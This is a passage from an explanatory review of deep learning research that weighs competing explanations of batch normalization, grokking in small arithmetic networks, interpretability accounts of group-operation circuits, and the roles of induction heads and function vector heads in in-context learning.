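The smoothness explanation is much better specified than internal covariate shift, but the experiments support it less directly than they count against internal covariate shift. Santurkar and colleagues tried dividing by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value or the largest value, instead of the standard deviation. These variants trained about as well as batch normalization and also smoothed the loss landscape, even though they made the layer inputs shift *more* than in a network with no normalization. This is further strong evidence against the original explanation, but it is only correlational evidence for smoothness, since every method that helped training also smoothed the landscape. A test as direct as their noise experiment would have kept batch normalization while making the landscape rough again, or smoothed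 the landscape without normalizing anything.

Later research has kept this idea but has not settled why normalization works. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2022 to 2024 that link normalization to lower sharpness. This means the loss rises less steeply around the solution, which helps a network do well on new data. The paper also lists other proposed explanations, including steadier gradients, less sensitivity to the starting parameters and automatic tuning of the learning rate.

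### Larger learning rates

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler explanation, that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, another kind of image network, also on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, they could use a learning rate of 0.1 and finish after 165 passes through the data. Without it, they had to reduce the rate to 0.0001 and train for about 2,400 passes, and the network was still less accurate.

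They then trained the normalized network at a learning rate of 0.0001 too, and its test accuracy was no higher than the unnormalized network's. At 0.003 its accuracy was in between. If the normalized network had kept its advantage at the low rate, their explanation would have failed.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) raises the possibility that batch normalization helps because it adds the trainable parameters γ and β. The result also counts against this explanation, because the normalized network had those parameters at the low learning rate too.

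To find out why unnormalized networks can't use large learning rates, Bjorck and colleagues examined the updates that made training collapse. During such an update, the activations grew from layer to layer until those near the output were orders of magnitude larger than those near the input. Batch normalization prevents this by resetting the scale at each layer. A single normalization layer at the end of the network was enough to allow a learning rate of 0.03 and gave about two-thirds of the full improvement in accuracy. Internal covariate shift can hardly explain this result, because all the earlier layers still had unnormalized inputs.

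Bjorck and colleagues' account of why larger learning rates improve test accuracy is weaker. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly random. They showed that the expected squared error of a step is at most α²*C*/|*B*|, where α is the learning rate, |*B*| the batch size and *C* a constant that depends on the network. Larger rates therefore allow more randomness, which other researchers believe steers training towards flatter parts of the loss landscape, where solutions generalise better. Bjorck and colleagues relied on that belief without testing it separately.

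The learning rate does not fully explain the Inception results either. The first two rows of the table use the same rate, yet batch normalization more than halved the number of steps. A higher rate may explain much of the further drop from 13.3 to 2.1 million steps, but the recipe changed in other ways too, so its share cannot be determined. That share may also vary between networks, since activations can grow over many more layers in a 110-layer network.

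The two replacement explanations are compatible. Long steps are safe where the slope changes slowly, and Santurkar and colleagues themselves said that smoothness permits larger learning rates. Bjorck and colleagues have the better experiment, but it addresses the coarser question of which training setting accounts for the benefit.

They wrote that internal covariate shift is so vaguely defined that it is hard to falsify, and argued that the idea is unnecessary, but they did not claim to have refuted it. As further evidence, they cited a method by Mishkin and Matas that normalizes the layers only once, when choosing the starting parameters. Nothing keeps the inputs steady after that, yet the networks performed almost as well as with batch normalization.

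### Networks that train well without normalization

If a network can do equally well without normalization, whatever replaced it may indicate what normalization was doing. Zhu and colleagues describe 2021 work in which Brock and colleagues trained high-performing ResNets without it. They chose the starting parameters carefully, normalized weights instead of activations, limited the size of gradients, and used heavy data augmentation.

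Zhu and colleagues studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers usually have layer normalization, which takes the mean and standard deviation across all the units for one token, instead of across all the examples for one unit. They plotted the outputs of these layers against the inputs in trained models, and the deeper layers gave S-shaped curves. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the extreme ones. So they replaced the layer with an S-shaped function, γ · tanh(α*x*) + β, where α is a learned number, which removed the need to compute a mean or variance.

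On ImageNet, a transformer that used tanh(αx) in place of layer normalization scored 82.5%, against 82.3% with layer normalization. Language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters matched the average scores of normalized versions on 15 tests, after some tuning of α's starting value. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept α, training of the image model collapsed after reaching 61% accuracy, so the squashing was essential. But α tended to follow the inverse of the standard deviation of the incoming values, which means the networks had still learned a rough form of normalization.

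Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested many more functions on the same kind of image model. A straight line failed, but one cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.2% accuracy, almost as good as layer normalization. Some functions with no upper limit also worked if they grew slowly enough. This fits Bjorck and colleagues' account, in which the danger is that large activations keep growing. The best function tested reached 82.8%, although it fitted the training data less closely than layer normalization did. Its advantage therefore came from generalising better and cannot be explained by easier optimisation alone.

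All this is only indirect evidence about *batch* normalization. In preliminary experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that their tanh function worked poorly as a replacement for it in ResNets, so batch normalization may have an effect there that squashing does not.

Internal covariate shift was still being used as an explanation at the end of 2025, when Chen and colleagues suggested that keeping a function's outputs centred on zero could reduce it. They tested centring by adding a constant to the outputs. For one function, adding 1 lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 81.6%, and adding 2 made training fail. But a constant moves the distribution once and does not make it drift during training, so the experiment shows that centring matters without testing whether internal covariate shift is the reason.

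### A defence, and the cost

In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi used internal covariate shift as a central example in a speech that compared deep learning to alchemy. Lipton, who also co-wrote the critique with Steinhardt, defended the explanation with Zhang and other colleagues in the batch normalization chapter of their textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021). They write that it deserves no more criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims that appear every year. They suspect it became the standard example because everyone knew batch normalization, which nearly all deployed image classifiers use.

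This is fair to Ioffe and Szegedy, who had good evidence for the method itself. But it adds no support for their explanation, and the same chapter concludes that reducing internal covariate shift does not seem to be a valid reason for the method's success. The chapter also warns against treating the smoother landscape as established fact.

It is hard to show that the wrong explanation did any harm. Batch normalization made training faster whatever the reason. Some researchers worked on methods to remove or limit the shift, but that work was not necessarily wasted. *Normalization Propagation*, for instance, avoids batch statistics, which are useless when a batch contains a single example.

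A more plausible harm is that the explanation drew attention away from some alternatives. Anyone who believed that batch normalization worked by stabilizing distributions had no reason to try a normalization that makes them less stable. Santurkar and colleagues tried several such normalizations, and one, which divides by the average absolute value, trained their 25-layer linear network better than batch normalization did. On VGG it did only about as well, so the missed opportunity may have been small.

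## Grokking: late generalisation in networks that learn arithmetic

The rival explanations of batch normalization address how a network trains but don't explain what the trained network computes. For some very small networks, researchers have worked out this computation in detail and tracked how it developed during training.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97. This arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 96, and counting starts again at 0 after 96. One divided by two is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is the same as 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or size. It trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible questions and was tested on the other half.

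The network answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 training steps. It did hardly better than chance on the test questions until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".

Test accuracy rose from about 1% to nearly 100%, with the same network earlier in training as the baseline. The researchers could list every possible question, so they knew that no test question had leaked into the training set. The data and architecture stayed the same, so the extra training must have caused the gain. The puzzle is what the network was still learning when it already made almost no mistakes on its training data.

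The wait depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a similar task, with 25–30% of all questions in the training set, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With plenty of data, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy.

### The circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They then used its parameters and activations to work out how it did the addition.

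The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. It represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Its middle layers combine the two inputs according to the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

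The last step gives every candidate answer *c* a score, called a logit:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113.

A clock face has 12 numbers, 30° apart, and on it 8 + 9 = 5. The number 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The first identity gives (−0.5)(0) − (−0.87)(−1) = −0.87, and the second gives (−0.87)(0) + (−0.5)(−1) = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 150°, the position of 5. The answer 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.87, and 11, on the opposite side, scores −1.

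On a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answers, so the network adds up the scores from several circles with different frequencies. With *k* = 5, consecutive numbers on the clock are 150° apart. The answer 5 again scores 1, but 4 and 6 now score −0.87. After adding the two circles, 5 has a total of 2 and the best wrong answers, 3 and 7, have a total of 1. Adding circles matters more with 113 numbers, because the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998.

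The network used five main frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores across all inputs and candidate answers. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, but deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, so the parts of the scores that the proposed algorithm leaves out were slightly harmful. When they instead removed the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the cosines and sines of these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

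### Watching the circuit grow

Nanda and colleagues then checked whether the circuit had been weaker while test accuracy was low. They applied two progress measures to copies of the network from throughout training.

*Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the scores except a constant and the parts that belong to the circuit's five frequencies. It is low when the circuit can do the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions after removing only those five frequencies from the scores. It is low when the network can answer those questions from memory, without the circuit.

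| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network was still learning even though its training loss stayed flat for 8,000 epochs. It was gradually switching from memorised answers to the circuit. Test performance jumped only in the last phase, when the network got rid of its memorised answers. Until then, the memorised answers presumably interfered on new questions by giving high scores to wrong answers.

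Calculating these measures requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network. They also conceded that the measures could not predict when a network would generalise.

### Why generalisation comes late

Knowing the circuit does not explain why it took thousands of epochs to become dominant. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) treats the algorithms for simple tasks as largely understood, but the training process that produces them as an open problem.

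Many explanations of the delay involve weight decay, a common technique that pulls all parameters towards zero throughout training. Nanda and colleagues' networks took longer to generalise with less weight decay, and never generalised without it or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions).

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay in generalisation to the weight norm, the overall size of a network's parameters. In this account, training loss is low at any sufficiently large norm, but test loss is low only within a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data almost immediately, but it generalises only after weight decay shrinks the norm into that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

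A delay can have a simple cause, as a linear model shows. Suppose a model predicts θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂, when the right answer is just *x*₁, and its only training example has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Fitting that example changes θ₁ but not θ₂, which only weight decay reduces. Let the loss be ½(θ₁ − 1)², with weight decay of strength 0.001, and start at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 10. After about 5 units of training time, θ₁ is within 1% of the right value. But θ₂ shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−0.001*t*) and takes about 4,600 units to fall to 0.1. In the meantime, the model fits its training data but gets new examples wrong whenever *x*₂ is not zero.

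*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that this kind of delay occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) had already reported grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. None of these models has anything like a trigonometric circuit, so late generalisation alone is no evidence that a network has learned one.

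Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking either, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network first trains "lazily", fitting the data by recombining its initial features, much as a linear model would. It later enters a "rich" phase and learns new features that suit the task. They expected generalisation to be delayed when the initial features suit the task badly, when the network starts out lazy, and when there is enough data to generalise eventually but not at once. They produced grokking without weight decay, as Leon (2026) notes in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*.

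*Position* (2025) cites experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which changes that take a network out of the lazy regime also removed the delay. One such change is to start with smaller weights. But the weight norm account also predicts that smaller starting weights will remove the delay, so that experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The two accounts may be compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift to the rich one. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal relationship between weight norm and delay unclear. Leon concludes that no unified explanation exists yet, perhaps because the accounts describe one process at different levels.

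### Predicting what had not been seen

A third account, circuit efficiency, has the most impressive test. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete inside the network. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the generalising one is more efficient, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. In a toy simulation, the delay before generalisation disappeared when both circuits formed equally fast, and generalisation never happened when the generalising circuit was less efficient.

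A memorising circuit has to store more with each extra training question, while a circuit that computes the sum can stay the same. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than computing for a small training set and less efficient for a large one, with a critical size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this.

They first checked the premise, using addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised, and others on large datasets, so that they relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but the generalising ones did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds.

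The most surprising prediction was "ungrokking". If a network that has already generalised continues training on a set below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and the network should lose its ability to answer new questions. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the pairs and then continuing on subsets of different sizes. As predicted, test accuracy stayed high for larger subsets and fell to nearly zero for smaller ones, with a sharp boundary between the two.

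Networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, which is called catastrophic forgetting, but here the networks trained only on a subset of the old examples. Varma and colleagues had also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, because it penalises both circuits at the same rate. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. If weight decay had simply been eroding the circuit, one would expect stronger decay to reduce accuracy more. The lazy-to-rich account does not obviously explain why a network would lose good features that still fit its data.

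The other new effect, "semi-grokking", is weaker evidence. Near the critical size, the two circuits might coexist, and test accuracy would then rise late but stop partway. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs and found at least six clear cases, one of which ended at 83% test accuracy. But they acknowledged that their theory did not strictly imply semi-grokking. It also allowed one circuit to dominate completely, so finding no cases would not have counted against it. Many other runs paused at middling accuracy and then generalised fully, and the researchers guessed that some of the six would have done so with more training.

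The circuit efficiency explanation depends on weight decay, so Power and colleagues' long run is a problem for it too. Varma and colleagues suggested that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits, in which case their account would be incomplete but not wrong. They did not explain why generalising circuits form more slowly. Generalisation also does not always replace memorisation. Leon describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which a network learned to classify new examples almost perfectly while still fitting the deliberately wrong labels in its training data.

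### The clock and the pizza

Networks can learn different algorithms for the same modular addition task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, including one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gave both inputs the same weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and added correctly. The first used Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, but the second used a different one, which they call the pizza.

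The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. For 8 + 9 on the clock face, the midpoint of 240° and 270° is 255°. Doubling gives 510°, or 150° after subtracting a full turn, which is again the position of 5. The numbers 2 and 3 also add up to 5, and doubling the angle of their midpoint, 75°, gives 150° too.

The pizza algorithm suits a network without adjustable attention. The clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that come from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm can double an angle *t* using the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*, and ordinary layers compute absolute values easily.

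The drawback is that midpoints can lose information. On a clock face, 2 and 8 are opposite each other, as are 3 and 9, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although one adds up to 10 and the other to 12. Pizza scores include an extra factor for this:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The factor gets smaller as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. If a network uses the pizza method, its score for the right answer should therefore depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the constant-attention network but not in the ordinary one. They also compared both formulas with the constant-attention network's scores, using one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like good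 evidence for the clock.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set anywhere between constant and ordinary. The learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and the switch came at higher attention in wider networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was about 6–12% for networks with two to four layers. The researchers left the non-circular solutions for later study.

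None of this contradicts Nanda and colleagues' description of their own network, but that description may not fit another network that has learned the same task.

### Three accounts of one network

The dispute over permutations was harder to resolve because it concerned the same architecture and task. A permutation rearranges objects, and doing one after another gives another permutation. Permutations form a mathematical group, as do the numbers modulo 113 under addition. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the network has to learn a table of 14,400 combinations. Researchers still use this task, for example in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026).

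Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns permutations into matrices and multiplies them. The matrices come from a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to each element *a* of a group so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). The network would compute this product, multiply it by the inverse of ρ(*c*) for each candidate answer *c*, and score *c* by the sum of the resulting matrix's diagonal entries, which is highest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and the method reduces to Nanda and colleagues' algorithm.

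Their evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, the same two accounted for the network's input and output parameters, and ablations had the expected effects.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup and found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. In their account, a typical neuron checks a simple fact, such as whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to position 5. If the first permutation moves object 1 to position 3, the neuron only has to check whether the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5. It can do this by assigning a number to each possible middle position, positive for one permutation and negative for the other, so that the two numbers cancel if the middle positions match.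 Twenty-five facts of this kind are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

The permutations that share such a property form a coset. Power and colleagues had already noticed permutations clustering by coset in plots of their network's output layer. Stander and colleagues showed that a network counting shared cosets would produce scores that correlate with the matrix formula, so much of the earlier evidence was consistent with both explanations.

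Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening on 128 trained networks. If the two numbers only have to cancel, reversing both signs should do no harm, but reversing one should sharply reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with one reversed. The neurons in these networks output zero for any negative sum, which loses information if the network only needs to know whether the sum is zero. When Stander and colleagues replaced this rule with the absolute value, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. That improvement is hard to explain if the networks multiply matrices.

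The results of these interventions only weakly support the coset account, although different results could have refuted it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues found that the network relies on small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. With four objects, for instance, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation's matrix moves the corners in the same way that the permutation moves the objects. The two earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not shown precisely how the neurons combine to give the answer.

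The new account also explained why networks learn one of the representations much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had been a puzzle. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the more common representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first takes 25 neurons and the second 100.

To verify the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about each network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the proposed mechanism exactly and calculated how much higher it scores the right answer than any other. Then they calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds the possible difference, the real network must be right. Testing all 14,400 combinations also gives the accuracy and requires no explanation,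 but a proof based on a good explanation should need less computation.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and on average it ran about three times as fast as testing every combination. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Many of these deviated from the proposed mechanism when inspected, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. The proof they built from the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. They warned that this doesn't refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of theirs may have been too pessimistic.

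### Does it happen in large language models?

Varma and colleagues gave a reason to expect less sudden improvement in large models. Grokking is sharp in arithmetic because the network has only two solutions, an efficient one that it learns slowly and an inefficient one that it learns quickly. Language modelling draws on many skills, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and their circuits probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. A large model could therefore learn some skills late without a visible jump in overall performance.

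*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports delayed generalisation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks. Generalisation could emerge well after the model had memorised its data, and during the transition the tokens' routes through the experts became more similar and more consistent. The paper presents these two properties as progress measures that need no separate test set. They would also have an advantage over restricted and excluded loss, which require someone to have worked out the final circuit. But a token's route shows only which experts process it, so the routing results support the finding of delayed generalisation without identifying a mechanism comparable to the addition circuit.

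Leon suggested in 2026 that encouraging grokking might make language models cheaper to train, but tested the proposed methods only on two small artificial tasks.

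## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

The circuits that explain grokking come from networks trained on a single artificial task. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed a mechanism for a much broader improvement that occurs early in the training of ordinary language models.

If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will probably continue with "late". Its parameters don't change while it processes the prompt, so it has to infer the task from the examples. This is in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt without further training. Many researchers use the term only for learning a task from a few examples, also called few-shot learning. Others use it more broadly to describe how a model predicts later words in a text better than earlier ones because it has more preceding text to use.

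Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, adopted the broader meaning. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, measured in nats. Their score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. It is negative when the later token is easier to predict. (Later papers reverse the subtraction, so that higher is better, and call the result the token-loss difference.)

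Early in training, the two losses differed by less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. This sudden improvement is the gain to be explained, and the baseline is the same model shortly before it.

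### How an induction head works

The proposed mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token, and takes information mainly from the positions where they match. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name first appears in a text, a previous-token head, in a layer before the induction head, copies information from each token to the next position. The position of "leys" then also records that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, the induction head's query matches keys that record "urs" as the preceding token. The head therefore attends to "leys" and raises its score as the next token.

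Without the previous-token head, the key for "leys" would contain no information about "urs", so an ordinary model needs at least two layers to form an induction head. The rule works for any A and B, including tokens that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by showing models a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely as the next output (copying).

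### Six arguments of unequal strength

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in models of any size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same window in which the score improved. Neither happened in one-layer models. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the two changes could have a common cause. For example, models might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would make other mechanisms possible too. They had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, so the timing for those models was imprecise.

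The models' errors changed as one would expect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at completing a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Understanding the text better in general would not obviously cause that mistake.

For their second argument, they changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head. Each head mixed the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

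*k*′ⱼ = *s* · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

The network learned the mixing share *s*, between 0 and 1. With the keys mixed, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Because the prediction could have failed, this result is better evidence than the timing alone. But mixing the keys would help any mechanism that depends on the preceding token, and the test covered only models with one or two layers.

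Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models with only attention layers, it showed that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Ordinary language models also have MLP layers, which process each token separately. Removing a head changes the input to these layers, which makes the effect of the removal harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models.

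The remaining arguments extend the claim to large models. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also performed more abstract tasks. One tracked the matching words in a translation. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1", in which the first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the number depended on the combination. This head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues also argued that the mechanism they had worked out in small models could match meanings as well as exact tokens, and that large and small models looked alike on all their measurements.

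They graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

One of their results should have raised doubts about the score. After the sudden improvement, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large models were better at predicting all tokens, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten. A measure that is about the same for small and large models is unlikely to capture the ability to learn a task from examples, which first attracted wide attention in a very large model, GPT-3.

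### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studied few-shot learning directly and found a different set of heads. Todd, Li and colleagues gave models prompts with examples of a task, such as words and their antonyms, and recorded each head's average output. Then they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. While a model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, that head was carrying information about the task.

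In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, researchers took the ten attention heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs for a task to get a "function vector". They then gave the model a word with no examples and added the vector to its activations about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions that the model could answer with ten examples. Adding the average activation of the whole layer instead gave only 9.5%.

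The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "The word 'x', means", adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced an antonym from 1.5% to 55%. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector specifies the task and later layers carry it out. A function vector may therefore explain how the model identifies the task, but not how it finds the opposite of a word.

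### Comparing the two kinds of heads

These experiments show that function vectors can trigger a task, but not that models depend on them. To find out which heads models need, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

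In the first ablations, removing either induction heads or function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads hurt it most. The top 2% of heads by each score overlapped little or not at all, but function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations of each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other.

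| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function vector heads | About the same as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Large drop | Smaller |

They concluded that earlier researchers had wrongly treated the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy as measures of the same ability, and had wrongly credited induction heads with the effects of heads that scored highly on both. Model size also mattered, since the two kinds of heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model.

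The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads. A head's function vector score measures how much it improves few-shot answers, while its induction score measures only how well it attends to the right place in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, but heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks are likely to matter for others. This bias doesn't affect the result for induction heads. If few-shot learning depended mainly on them, removing them should have hurt performance more than removing random heads.

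The split has since appeared in newly trained models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models of about 3 billion parameters: a standard model, a grown model that had gained depth during training by duplicating its layers, and a looped model that ran some layers twice. In all three, function vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads more for the token-loss difference. But removing many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, so the importance of these heads depends partly on how the model is built.

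### Training a model with less reason to copy

Induction heads might still be necessary earlier in training. In the models Yin and Steinhardt tracked, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, might help models develop the more complex function vector heads, and that removing induction heads during training could test this.

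In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they left out the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier repetition, which was 31.7% of all tokens. The model still read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. As a control, they trained another model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

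| | Normal training | No loss on copyable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever exceeded 80% on prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy, average of 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The control model repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the loss of copying. The 34 tasks require answers that the model has to produce itself, such as the capital of a country, and few-shot learning on them developed about as well without the sudden formation of induction heads. The last row shows that some of the normal model's success came from repeating answers in the examples.

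The token-loss difference, by contrast, jumped under normal training but got worse over time in the model without an incentive to copy. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only for tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model showed no jump either. The sudden gain that Olsson and colleagues tried to explain was therefore largely a gain in copying.

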